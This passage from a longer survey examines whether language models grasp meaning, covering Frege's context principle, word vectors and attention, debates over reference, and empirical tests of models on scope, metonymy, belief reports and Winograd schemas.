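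Saba could have people check the answers, but a thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives and verbs could again require up to a million judgments. In another draft, *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024), he meant to explain how language models could help, but the section "LLMs Can Help Us Get There" contains only the words "To be written."

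## The opposing view that language models learn meaning from context

Saba wanted to copy what GPT-4 had learned from text into a web of labelled symbols. Defenders of neural networks think this step is unnecessary, because the numbers inside a model can represent meaning without labels. They can also cite Frege's context principle, because nobody gives a language model the meaning of a word in isolation. The model learns every word from passages that contain it, and it interprets each new occurrence using the words around it.

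### From neighbouring words to vectors

The American linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. Three years later, the British linguist J. R. Firth summed up the idea: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" For example, someone who reads "Ana tuned her zindle before the concert, but then one of its strings snapped" can tell without a definition that a zindle is a musical instrument.

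Early programs counted how often each word occurred near certain others. If "oboe" occurs 30 times near "concert" and twice near "engine", its vector begins (30, 2). "Clarinet" will have a similar vector and "lorry" a very different one. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, which uses prediction instead of counting. A small network predicts a missing word and adjusts its weights after each error. After training, the weights attached to a word serve as its vector. Grindrod points out that researchers were persuaded that such vectors represent meaning because the vectors improved programs for many other tasks, and that success at predicting missing words did little to persuade them.

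Word2vec gives each spelling a single vector, so "bank" has the same vector in "the savings bank" and "the river bank". Adding up a sentence's word vectors gives the same total for "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog".

### How attention changes the vector for "bank"

A transformer starts with one vector per word too, but then revises it. From each word's vector it computes three new lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value, using weights it learned in training. To revise "bank", it

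1. multiplies the query for "bank" by the key for each word in the passage, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that word,
2. turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and
3. multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results.

The second step usually uses softmax, which gives a word with score s the weight eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the words.

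Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the first for finance and the second for landscape:

the = (0, 0), savings = (2, 0), river = (0, 2), bank = (1, 1).

To keep the sums short, let each word's query, key and value all equal its vector. In "the savings bank", the score for "savings" is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the other scores follow in the same way:

| Word | Score | Weight | Weight × value |
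|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.06 | (0, 0) |
| savings | 2 | 0.47 | (0.94, 0) |
| bank | 2 | 0.47 | (0.47, 0.47) |

The last column adds up to about (1.4, 0.5), so "bank" has moved towards finance. In "the river bank", the same calculation gives about (0.5, 1.4), which is closer to landscape.

Real models use much longer vectors, and their numbers don't have labels such as "finance". The models also add a code for each word's position, so they represent "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" differently. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, runs 96 such calculations in parallel in each of its 96 layers, so it can pick up many kinds of relation between words.

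Ghojogh and Babaie (2023), in *On Philomatics and Psychomatics for Combining Philosophy and Psychology with Mathematics*, say that attention basically uses Frege's context principle, and they too give "bank" as an example. The comparison is loose, because Frege's principle was not about ambiguous words, and a transformer gives "bank" a vector before any context affects it.

Training is a closer parallel. The starting vector for "bank" begins as random numbers and changes only to improve the model's predictions about some passage, so it ends up holding whatever helps to predict passages containing "bank". This resembles the view that a word's meaning is what it contributes to sentences, except that the vector contributes to predictions instead of truth conditions. The starting vector is also the same in every passage, so the model can use it in passages it has never seen, much as a compositional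 theory uses a word's meaning in new sentences.

### What transformers suggest about words and context

Grindrod asks what theory of meaning would be true if transformers did interpret sentences and the revised vectors were their interpretations. He compares this "transformer theory" with existing views about sentences such as "Stokes is ready", which may be true if the question is whether Stokes is ready to leave for a party and false if the question is whether he is ready to be a parent.

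Semantic minimalists hold that a sentence has a literal meaning, which stays the same even when speakers use the sentence to say something more specific. Radical contextualists reply that a word's standing meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a speaker says, so context always has to turn it into something else. In a transformer, a word's starting vector plays the role of standing meaning and has the same format as the revised vectors that attention produces, which fits minimalism. But attention practically always changes the starting vector, so the literal meaning almost never reaches the final interpretation. Grindrod concludes that the transformer theory lies between the two views.

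The shared format doesn't prove that the starting vectors are complete meanings, so Grindrod cites evidence that they carry a good deal of meaning. In Google's model BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses", "dog" and "cattle". When other researchers replaced a transformer's starting vectors with word2vec's, the transformer classified documents as accurately as before.

The theory's treatment of ambiguity is stranger. Most linguists treat "bank" as two words that happen to sound alike, but "book", which can mean an object or its content, as one word with related senses. A transformer starts with a single vector in both cases. The nearest neighbours of BERT's vector for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder", but also "pop" and "punk". The model has to recover the right meaning from this mixture each time the word appears.

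A more serious problem for appealing to Frege here is that transformers have no explicit representation of what a sentence means. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if the previous sentence is "London is the capital of England", although the meaning of "Birds fly" does not. Grindrod expects that sentence meanings are latent in the vectors, since chatbots can say what a sentence means, but how they are encoded is still an open question. Attention treats words in the previous sentence the same way as words in the current one, so it doesn't give sentences the special status that Frege gave them.

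### Whether neighbouring words are the right kind of context

In 2022, the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Manning used the example of the shehnai to argue that language models learn meanings. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows something about what the word means. Manning concluded that understanding meaning consists in understanding such connections, which language models also learn.

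In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* (2025), Durt objects that this person already knows what "Indian" and "oboe" mean. Someone who knew all the relations between the characters in a Chinese book, but not what any of them meant, would not understand the book. Durt calls the text surrounding a word its "co-text" and reserves "context" for everything that bears on the word's meaning, including the situation, the speaker's purposes and the shared world. A child may learn "cat" from one example because the furry animal is already part of the child's world, whereas a model has only co-text.

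Durt thinks the models can do more than repeat what they have read. People wrote the training text in real situations, so its patterns reflect how people use language, and a model can recombine them to make up for much of the context it lacks. But he denies that cameras or motors would give a model understanding, because it would receive their signals as more data. This argument may also rule out human understanding, since a brain too receives only signals from the eyes and ears. Durt could answer that a child's dealings with cats mean something to the child before it learns any words, but then he would need to explain why a machine's dealings with things could never mean anything to the machine.

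Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that adding a camera or a robot body isn't enough to make a model's states refer to things, but they also deny that it is necessary. In their view, an internal state refers to something in the world if training selected it because it carries information that guides successful behaviour, and training on text prediction may select such states in certain domains.

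Durt's distinction is a less decisive objection to using Frege's principle than it looks, because Frege's "context" was itself a piece of text, the sentence. Durt's wider notion is closer to Wittgenstein's. But Frege's sentences have truth conditions, unlike a list of neighbouring words. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" surround "Paris" with almost the same words, and nothing in the text shows which one is true.

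Defenders of language models can reply that text still contains evidence about truth. People mostly write what they believe, so "Paris is the capital of France" is much more common than its negation, and a system that predicts text well must account for the difference "not" makes. In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues formalized this idea by imagining a learner that can check, for any two expressions in any context, whether they have the same denotation (the thing or truth value they stand for). They proved that such a learner can work out which expressions are equivalent if each expression has the same denotation wherever it occurs.

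### An experiment with two artificial languages

Wu, Merrill and colleagues, in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2023), tested whether real language models can do this by reading text, without asking questions. They invented a language with the symbols T for "true" and F for "false", brackets, and signs for "and", "or" and "not". The training text consisted of about 819 million equations between sentences with the same truth value, such as

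(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F),

where both sides are false. No equation had a bare T or F on one side, so the text never directly gave the value of a sentence.

The second language had the same grammar, but (¬T) changed the meaning of any T in the expression it was joined to, and (¬F) did the same to F. For example, ((¬T) ∨ T) is true in the first language but false in the second, because (¬T) makes the last T mean "false".

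The researchers trained two small transformers from scratch on each language. One predicted the next symbol, like GPT-2, and the other filled in missing symbols, like the 2019 model RoBERTa. They then trained a "probe", a simple classifier that uses a model's vectors for two new sentences to predict whether the sentences have the same value. A more flexible probe could give some symbols in a sentence more weight than others. In a test without a probe, the model had to complete an equation with T or F. Guessing would get 50% right in every test.

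| | Fixed meanings | Shifting meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Next-symbol model, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-symbol model, flexible probe | 100% | 82.5% |
| Next-symbol model, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Gap-filling model, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Gap-filling model, flexible probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Gap-filling model, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

When meanings were fixed, both models learned from strings of symbols alone to evaluate sentences they had never seen. This is strong evidence against the claim that no system can learn anything about meaning from form alone. The task was harder when meanings shifted, but the next-symbol model still did much better than chance. Its average of 82.5% understates what it learned, because one of the five probes failed completely, at about 50%, so the other four must have averaged about 90%.

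However, the training text was unusually helpful because, for every equation a = b, it also contained b = a, a = a and b = b. Ordinary text contains few sentences of the form a = a, such as "Corgis are corgis". When Wu and colleagues left out a = a and b = b, the accuracy of the next-symbol model with the simple probe fell to chance.

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and BERT on English sentences of the kind that led Frege to distinguish sense from reference. Anyone who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos, but a woman who wants to meet Yuri Gagarin may not want to meet the first person in space if she doesn't know they are the same person. Wu and colleagues proved that a compositional language with such sentences can't give every expression a fixed denotation. If it did, "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" would have the same denotation everywhere, and exchanging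 them could never change the meaning of a sentence.

A probe classified sentences by whether replacing a name with a description would leave their meaning unchanged. It scored 100% when each sentence had one verb, but it could do this just by detecting verbs like "want". When each sentence contained both a verb like "speak" and a verb like "want", as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", it scored 50.4% with GPT-2 and 51.0% with BERT. Further experiments suggested that the models could learn the distinction from labelled examples. Both models are also tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion and 340 million weights, so their failure is weak evidence about what models can represent in late 2026.

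Later studies have looked for meaning inside larger models trained on ordinary text. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites several, including one from 2024 by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT. They found that a linear formula could recover places' latitude and longitude from a model's vectors for their names. A model can therefore learn facts about how places are arranged without seeing a map. Their study goes beyond Wu and colleagues' experiment, which tested only whether expressions were equivalent.

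### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Even if a model learns how places are arranged, the word "Madrid" in its output may still not refer to Madrid. The permutation argument showed that one can change what every word refers to without changing the truth value of any sentence, so something besides the sentences must connect words with things.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that a word's history can connect it to what it refers to. If ants left a trail in the sand that happened to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they would have said nothing. But if a logic student who has just read this sentence, and knows nothing else about Peano, sends it to a friend, the student has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this. The student has never met Peano and has only one substantial belief about him,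 which is wrong. The student's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because its history leads back to him through other people's use of it.

This is an application of externalism, a view Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. In Putnam's best-known example, people on a distant planet use the word "water" for the liquid in their rivers, which looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. People wrote the text that language models learn from, so its words have histories too. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's isolation from the world does not prevent its words from referring. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers the way Luke does.

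Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone doesn't determine reference. An explanation of why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen must mention something true of H₂O but not of oxygen. The history of the word doesn't provide this, because oxygen was also present wherever people used "water" for H₂O. Appealing to experts doesn't help much, since chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

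This problem arises for human speakers too. Earlier speakers must have done whatever made "water" a word for the compound, and Luke can benefit from it without repeating it. A model might be able to do the same. But Ostertag points out that, for Kripke, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so their use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he has doubts about both. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention may be very slight, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a community of speakers.

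Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that meaning of any kind requires intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that her statement is false, so her intention determines what "bat" means here. They argue that a model has nothing that could determine the word's meaning in this way, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

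That is true only of the starting vector, which attention then revises, as it did for "bank". Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study in which BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. However, a model could distinguish a word's senses without intending any of them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on this mistake. Imagine a community that produces exactly the same texts as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and would give the same answers. This shows that the weights alone don't determine what the words refer to, but externalists already believe that, just as they believe that two people with matching brains on Putnam's two planets can use the same word to refer to different things.

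Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots seem to make statements only because users read their output as if a competent speaker had produced it. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn a great deal from it.

### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard sorts the views in this debate by their answers to two questions, whether models have inferential semantics and whether they have referential semantics. Inferential semantics is a grasp of how expressions relate to one another, such as that a car is a vehicle, while referential semantics connects expressions with the world.

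| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes, because the model's vectors are arranged like the things they stand for |
| 4 | yes | yes, because of the history of the words |
| 5 | yes | only in chatbots that learned from human feedback |

He assigns Mandelkern and Linzen to position 4 and Baggio and Murphy (2024) to position 2. Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* criticizes Mandelkern, Linzen and other externalists.

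Søgaard thinks position 1 can be true only if models have memorized all their inferences, which they can't have done because they are too small to store more than a fraction of their training data. Against position 2, he points out that programs can line up the vectors for two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without seeing any translations. This is possible only if the vectors are arranged in much the same way in both languages. Researchers have also matched vectors from text with vectors from images.

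Matching English vectors with German ones shows that the two sets share a structure, but it doesn't show what either set is about. Matching vectors with images comes closer to showing this, because a camera has recorded the things themselves. Søgaard calls a match with other representations "weak" referential semantics, to distinguish it from a connection with the world itself. He adds that models use this structure to make their predictions, so it isn't just the researchers' interpretation.

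He objects to position 5 on the grounds that a chatbot could be identical to the model it came from, if its extra training changed nothing. He thinks it would be absurd if only one of them understood language. But externalists already accept that two identical speakers can refer to different things if their histories differ, so they need not find this absurd. Søgaard's better argument against relying on history alone is that a model that had learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops in its training text would have the same historical connection to Peano as any other model.

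He therefore favours a sixth position, on which reference depends on both the structure inside a model and the history of its words. The reference of names may depend more on history, and that of colour words more on structure. This position fits the examples better than either factor alone, but it doesn't explain how much structure a model needs before it can inherit a reference.

### Vectors that combine by grammar

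Some researchers have tried to combine the vectors of distributional semantics according to grammar, as Montague did with logical meanings. Bob Coecke and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2008 using mathematics that also describes how quantum systems combine. In their model, a noun is a vector, and a transitive verb is a table of numbers that combines with the vectors of the verb's subject and object.

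Suppose the first number in a noun's vector says how much the thing is like an animal and the second how much it is like food:

dog = (0.9, 0.1), bone = (0.2, 0.8).

A simple table for "eats" could multiply the subject's first number by the object's second and ignore the other numbers. "Dog eats bone" gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and "Bone eats dog" gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The results differ because the grammar determines which noun is the subject and which is the object. In the full method, the result for a sentence can be a vector instead of a single number.

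In "Frege in Space" (2014), Marco Baroni, Raffaella Bernardi and Roberto Zamparelli propose a method for learning such tables from text. To learn the table for "red", a program compares the vector for "car" with the vector for "red car", treated as a single word. It repeats this with many other nouns and finds the one table that best turns the nouns' vectors into the phrases' vectors. It can then apply the table to a noun it has never seen with "red". The title alludes to Frege's idea that a predicate is a function with a gap for a name.

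These systems show that a compositional theory can use vectors as meanings, because Montague's equation doesn't require word meanings to be any particular kind of thing. In practice, though, if nouns and sentences have vectors of 300 numbers, the table for one transitive verb has 27 million numbers (300 × 300 × 300), and few verbs occur often enough in text to estimate them reliably. Transformers avoid this problem by using the same weights for all words, but they give up the explicit grammar that made these systems compositional by design.

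Coecke (2021), in *Compositionality as we see it, everywhere around us*, quotes both of Frege's principles. He thinks the usual idea of compositionality, in which meaning flows only from the parts to the whole, fits badly with context. A "black metal fan" may be a fan of black metal or a metal fan that is black. Readers can't tell which words belong together until they know what the phrase means, so Coecke wants meaning to flow in both directions. A defender of the usual idea can answer that compositionality applies to a phrase once its words have been grouped. The example shows that grouping the words takes context, but it doesn't show that the meaning of "black metal" plus "fan" depends on anything besides its parts.

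### Whether the context principle favours vectors or symbols

Under Frege's context principle, researchers look for a word's meaning in the sentences that use it, but the principle doesn't specify what form that meaning takes. A linguist who compares sentences can arrive at a symbolic formula for "every", while a network that learns from sentences ends up with a vector for "bank". Both methods follow the principle, as does Saba's when he builds his hierarchy from what people can sensibly say.

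The context principle alone doesn't support either side. Symbolic theorists can add Frege's view that a sentence has truth conditions and that its parts matter because of what they contribute to those conditions. A logical formula states the truth conditions explicitly, while researchers still have to search for them in a transformer. But this advantage comes from Frege's logic, and although it makes truth conditions easier for people to find, it doesn't show that the network fails to represent them.

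Defenders of vectors can add that surrounding words change what a word contributes in more ways than any dictionary could list. "Green" is an example, if Travis is right about the painted leaves. A system that computes a new vector for a word in each passage seems well suited to handling this variation. But Frege did not claim in 1884 that a word's contribution varies in this way, and a symbolic system could also adjust a word's meaning to its surroundings if it had rules for doing so.

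The context principle and compositionality are both compatible with representing meanings as symbols or as vectors. Compositionality is harder for a trained network to satisfy, because training does not guarantee that a word will contribute the same thing to a new combination as it did to familiar ones, so experiments have to test whether it does.

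## Tests of the inferences that language models were said to miss

In 2023, Saba predicted that language models, whatever their size or design, "will always fail to make the correct inferences" with several kinds of sentence. As evidence, he printed 12 prompts, each with one answer from GPT and his explanation of what was wrong with it. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* repeated the prediction in 2024 after tests of several models, of which GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 did best.

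The prompts fall into six categories. Here is one from each, slightly shortened:

| Category | Sentence | GPT's answer | Saba's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Mary gave a very informed talk. | The talk was informed. | Mary was informed. |
| Substitution | Mary taught her brother that 7 + 9 = 16. | √256 can replace 16. | It can't. |
| Copredication | The newspaper on the table was my favourite until it fired my favourite columnist. | "It" is the newspaper on the table. | "It" is the organization. |
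| Quantifier scope | Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment. | There is one such state. | There are several. |
| Attachment | Put the book on the table in the briefcase. | The table is in the briefcase. | The book goes into the briefcase. |
| Metonymy | The loud omelet wants another beer. | The sentence seems to contain an error. | Someone eating an omelet wants a beer. |

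Copredication is using one word for two types of thing at once, here a copy of a newspaper and the company that publishes it. Attachment concerns which other words a phrase belongs with. Metonymy is using the word for one thing to refer to a related thing, as when a waiter calls a customer "the omelet".

GPT made some glaring mistakes, such as putting a table inside a briefcase and accepting a sentence in which a wet newspaper fires an editor. Saba argues that models make these mistakes because they rely on statistical patterns, such as an adjective usually describing the noun after it, and lack the background knowledge that people use.

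He also expected larger models to do no better with substitution, because neural networks compute with numbers and so, he thinks, can deal only with extensions. "16" and "√256" have the same extension. But a model receives these expressions as different tokens, with different vectors. Computers store text as numbers, so a number in a computer can stand for an expression as well as for its value. If a model treats the two expressions as interchangeable, the reason is not that it is unable to distinguish them.

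### Problems with the prompts

A dozen answers can show that a model makes certain mistakes, but not how often. If a model gets 80% of such sentences right, someone who tries ten of them still has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of finding at least one mistake. Saba predicts that models will "always fail", but his abstract says that they "often" fail, and he reports that they failed "most" of his scope tests, so they must have passed some. If "always fail" means that no model ever gets such a sentence right, his own tests refuted the prediction. A more interesting reading is that no model will ever be reliable, and testing that requires many sentences and a comparison with people.

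People might not give Saba's answers either. He holds that in "the thoughtful gift she received from David", the word "thoughtful" describes David, not the gift. In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, he argues that an acquisition can be timely but not brilliant, because only people are brilliant, but English speakers often call ideas and chess moves brilliant. In "The gangsters decided to sell the shotguns in the U-Haul truck", he takes the truck to be the location of the guns, not of the sale, but gangsters might well sell guns from a truck.

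Some of his answers about belief and knowledge are also disputable. If John likes to see movies about Billy the Kid, does he like to see movies about William H. Bonney, who was the same man? Saba says no, because John might not know the other name. But linguists distinguish two readings of such sentences. On the "de dicto" reading, the name reflects how John thinks of the man, so "Bonney" can't replace it. On the "de re" reading, the name is just the speaker's way of identifying the man, so the answer is yes whatever John calls him. Saba lists this distinction among the tests he had yet to report, although it affects the correct answers to the ones he had already done.

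In another example, John knows Maria, who is a talented dancer, and Saba faults a model for concluding that John knows a dancer. He points out that John may not be aware of it. But the conclusion follows in ordinary first-order logic, whether John is aware of it or not:

Knows(John, Maria) ∧ Dancer(Maria) → ∃x (Knows(John, x) ∧ Dancer(x))

Wu and colleagues, whose experiments used similar sentences about beliefs and wishes, suspected that people without training would often accept the substitutions too. They thought people could easily learn the task, so it is still reasonable to give it to a model. But it would be a mistake to assume that any competent speaker would give the logician's answer.

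### Quantifier scope

The most careful of these tests is on scope. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work by Saba on how background knowledge helps people choose between readings, as it does with his sentences about jailed activists. They took sentences from the logic puzzles in law school admission tests, adapted some of them, and kept 153 for which people clearly preferred one reading. The researchers gave a model each sentence with two statements, one for each reading, and asked it to choose the more likely one. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the statements, so a model that always chose the first would score 50%. As a control, they also presented the two statements without the sentence.

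| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | not tested |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% |

The control shows that a model can answer many questions correctly by choosing whichever statement is more plausible in general. GPT-3 scored no higher when it was given the sentence. GPT-4 scored 23 points higher with the sentence, and it did just as well when the preferred reading reversed the order of the quantifiers. The correct answer was whatever most people chose, so GPT-4's score of 98% means that it agreed with the majority more often than the average person did. It scored 96% on a larger set of 837 sentences, most of which it had drafted itself.

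Saba's prediction that models will always fail is therefore false for scope, at least when one reading is clearly preferred. GPT-4 was already available when Saba made it.

A second experiment tested whether models register that a sentence has two readings. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can continue with "He likes those two professors", if he always meets the same two, or with "It's a different pair each time". Call these continuations F₁ and F₂, and call the sentence S. Now take a similar sentence, S′, that allows only F₁, such as "Bachi usually meets the same two professors". A model that registers the ambiguity should prefer F₁ more strongly after S′ than after S. The researchers measured the difference as

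α = log [P(F₁ | S′) / P(F₂ | S′)] − log [P(F₁ | S) / P(F₂ | S)].

If F₁ is 20 times as probable as F₂ after S′ but only twice as probable after S, then α is log 20 − log 2, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. GPT-3.5 had a positive α for all 29 sentences in the first set and for 90% of a larger set of 110. GPT-4 could not be tested because OpenAI did not release the necessary probabilities.

Two studies from 2023 had found that models handle ambiguity badly, mostly by asking them to explain what an ambiguous sentence could mean or to translate it into logic. Kamath and colleagues suggest that models may pick up both readings without being able to describe them reliably. If so, the same problem would affect several of Saba's prompts, which use the question of what a word or phrase "modifies", something many people who understand "a thoughtful gift" would struggle to answer.

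Small models interpret some sentences differently from people. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, compared seven of them with speakers of English and Chinese. People who read "A child climbed every tree" prefer the reading in which one child climbed them all. Four of the seven models significantly favoured the reading of such English sentences in which different children climbed different trees. But the largest model had seven billion parameters and most of the models dated from 2018 or 2019, so this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

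### Adjectives and metonymy

Saba asked which noun an adjective describes, while Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked whether a noun still applies once an adjective modifies it. A counterfeit dollar bill isn't a dollar bill, but a fake watch is usually still a watch. Sometimes the answer depends on the situation. A fake crowd may count as a crowd if it's made up of paid actors, but probably not if it's made up of painted dummies.

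The researchers used 56 short stories that settled such questions. The largest version of Llama 3 and two other models did about as well as people. Without a story, people often disagreed with one another, and even the best models matched the spread of human answers for at most 75% of the 798 combinations. The models did poorly on unusual cases, such as whether a "homemade cat" is a cat.

Models did about as well on combinations that never occurred in a large collection of web text as on common ones. This is evidence against Saba's comparison of language models to a lookup table, although the researchers leave open whether the models combine meanings or use some other shortcut.

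Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested metonymy with invented words, so that models couldn't rely on phrases they had seen. In one story, Jim rinses a "glempkit" under the tap and corks it, so it must be a container, and then he sips it. In another, he blends a "tropmir" with milk, so it must be a substance, and then he chips it. People often use the word for a container to refer to its contents, as in "drained the bottle", but rarely the reverse, so the first story should sound more natural. Two human annotators chose the expected story 94% of the time.

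| | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 87% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (chat version) | 74% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. Qwen3's lead may come partly from the scoring method, because the researchers scored it by the probabilities it gave the sentences and the other three models by their explicit choices. GPT-4o-mini's fall from 99% to 60% suggests that it relied heavily on familiar words. GPT-5.4 also did worse than people with the invented words, but it still got many right. The test is also limited, because one can judge that a sentence sounds natural without working out what Jim drank.

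Models do less well when they have to label metonymy. For *ConMeC* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2025), two people marked whether a given noun was metonymic in each of 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia. A sentence like those in the collection might say that a "desk" called the police, meaning the people who work at the desk. GPT-4o labeled 82.6% of the sentences correctly, but always answering "no" would give 71.4%. It found only about 60% of the metonymies, while a much smaller BERT model trained on part of the collection found 74%.

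BERT had an advantage because its training data included examples of what the annotators counted as metonymy, which isn't always obvious. When Ghosh and Jiang asked more directly whether a word's reference had shifted, models classified "she browses a newspaper" as a shift, on the grounds that she is looking at the contents. Ghosh and Jiang counted this as an error. Yet Saba says models miss this very difference between a newspaper and its contents.

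The metonymy in "the loud omelet" may be easier to detect than most, because omelets can't be loud or want beer. *MetFuse* (2026) tested four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all detected metonymy better when the same sentence also contained a metaphor. The clash in meaning makes it harder to take the noun literally.

None of these studies tests Saba's newspaper prompts directly. A good test would need human ratings, because copredication, the use of a word in two senses at once, can be more or less acceptable. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) found this in 8,640 judgments of such sentences from 192 people.

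### Belief and knowledge

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and BERT, and later work hasn't settled whether newer models can tell when one name can replace another. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) observes that earlier tests of language models had not explicitly compared extensional with intensional interpretation. It also cites results in which an older model, T5, did badly at an extensional task but well at translating sentences into formal expressions, which the paper counts as an intensional task. If that pattern is general, it is roughly the reverse of what one would expect from Saba's view of networks as "purely extensional".

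More recent studies have tested the simpler task of distinguishing what a person believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a set of 13,000 questions called KaBLE. Some have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but models got only 54.4% of these questions right when X was false. They did better on questions about other people's beliefs, getting 80.7% right.

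Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the reason. They gave ten openly available models the same kind of question with 18 different expressions, and then added an instruction that either required the model to check whether X was true or forbade it to. These are the scores for false claims:

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | Must not check |
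|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "I think" and similar | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models often answered a different question, whether X is true. They answered correctly on 25.1% of the false claims when they checked the facts in their written reasoning, and on 75.8% when they didn't. A single instruction removed much of the problem, so most of these errors don't come from an inability to distinguish belief from fact. The remaining errors are surprising for such an easy question. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

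Working out what someone else knows is harder. In one of Saba's better examples, Devon knows that every client is a student, and Olga is a client. The models he tried concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student. Saba is clearly right that this doesn't follow, since Devon may not know that Olga is a client, and later evidence suggests that he had found a real weakness. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (January 2026) tested whether models can predict what people will do from what they know, and notice when someone seems to know something they couldn't. Most of the leading models it tested did little better than chance and far worse than people. Models had matched people on the classic tests of this ability, which may have hidden the weakness.

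### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The sentences about the trophy and the suitcase come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an earlier test that went through the same cycle. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed it in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair of sentences about demonstrators in 1972.

Levesque wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. A program can do well in that test by making jokes and changing the subject. Levesque's questions have correct answers, so they need no judge. They come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "big" or "small" in the trophy sentence, and changing that word changes the answer. Levesque meant the questions to be easy for people but impossible to answer using simple statistics about which words appear together.

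No system beat chance on the Winograd Schema Challenge until 2018, when one scored 57.1%, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In 2019, a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about as well as people. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) called their history of the test *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They had little reason to exaggerate the machines' success, since two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge, and another, Gary Marcus, is a well-known critic of language models.

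The successful systems had trained on many problems of the same kind, so they may have learned to pass the test without learning much about the world. Some of the questions were also easier than Levesque intended. In "The race car overtook the school bus because it was going fast," a program can choose the race car as the referent of "it" just because "race car" and "fast" often occur together.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed stricter scoring that counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A program that always chooses the trophy gets 50% under the old method and 0% under the new one. Without special training, popular language models of the time did no better than chance under the stricter method. Elazar and colleagues concluded that progress on the test did not necessarily mean progress in common sense.

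Others have suggested asking programs to explain their answers. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* points out that good questions would then be harder to write, and that free-form explanations would be harder to mark, whereas easy marking was one of the test's main attractions.

If a system passed because it had learned from text that things don't fit into smaller containers, it was arguably using common sense, even if it learned this statistically. But a high score shows this kind of learning only if the test excludes easier patterns, like the link between race cars and speed. Scoring in pairs helps to rule these out, as does the control that Kamath and colleagues used.

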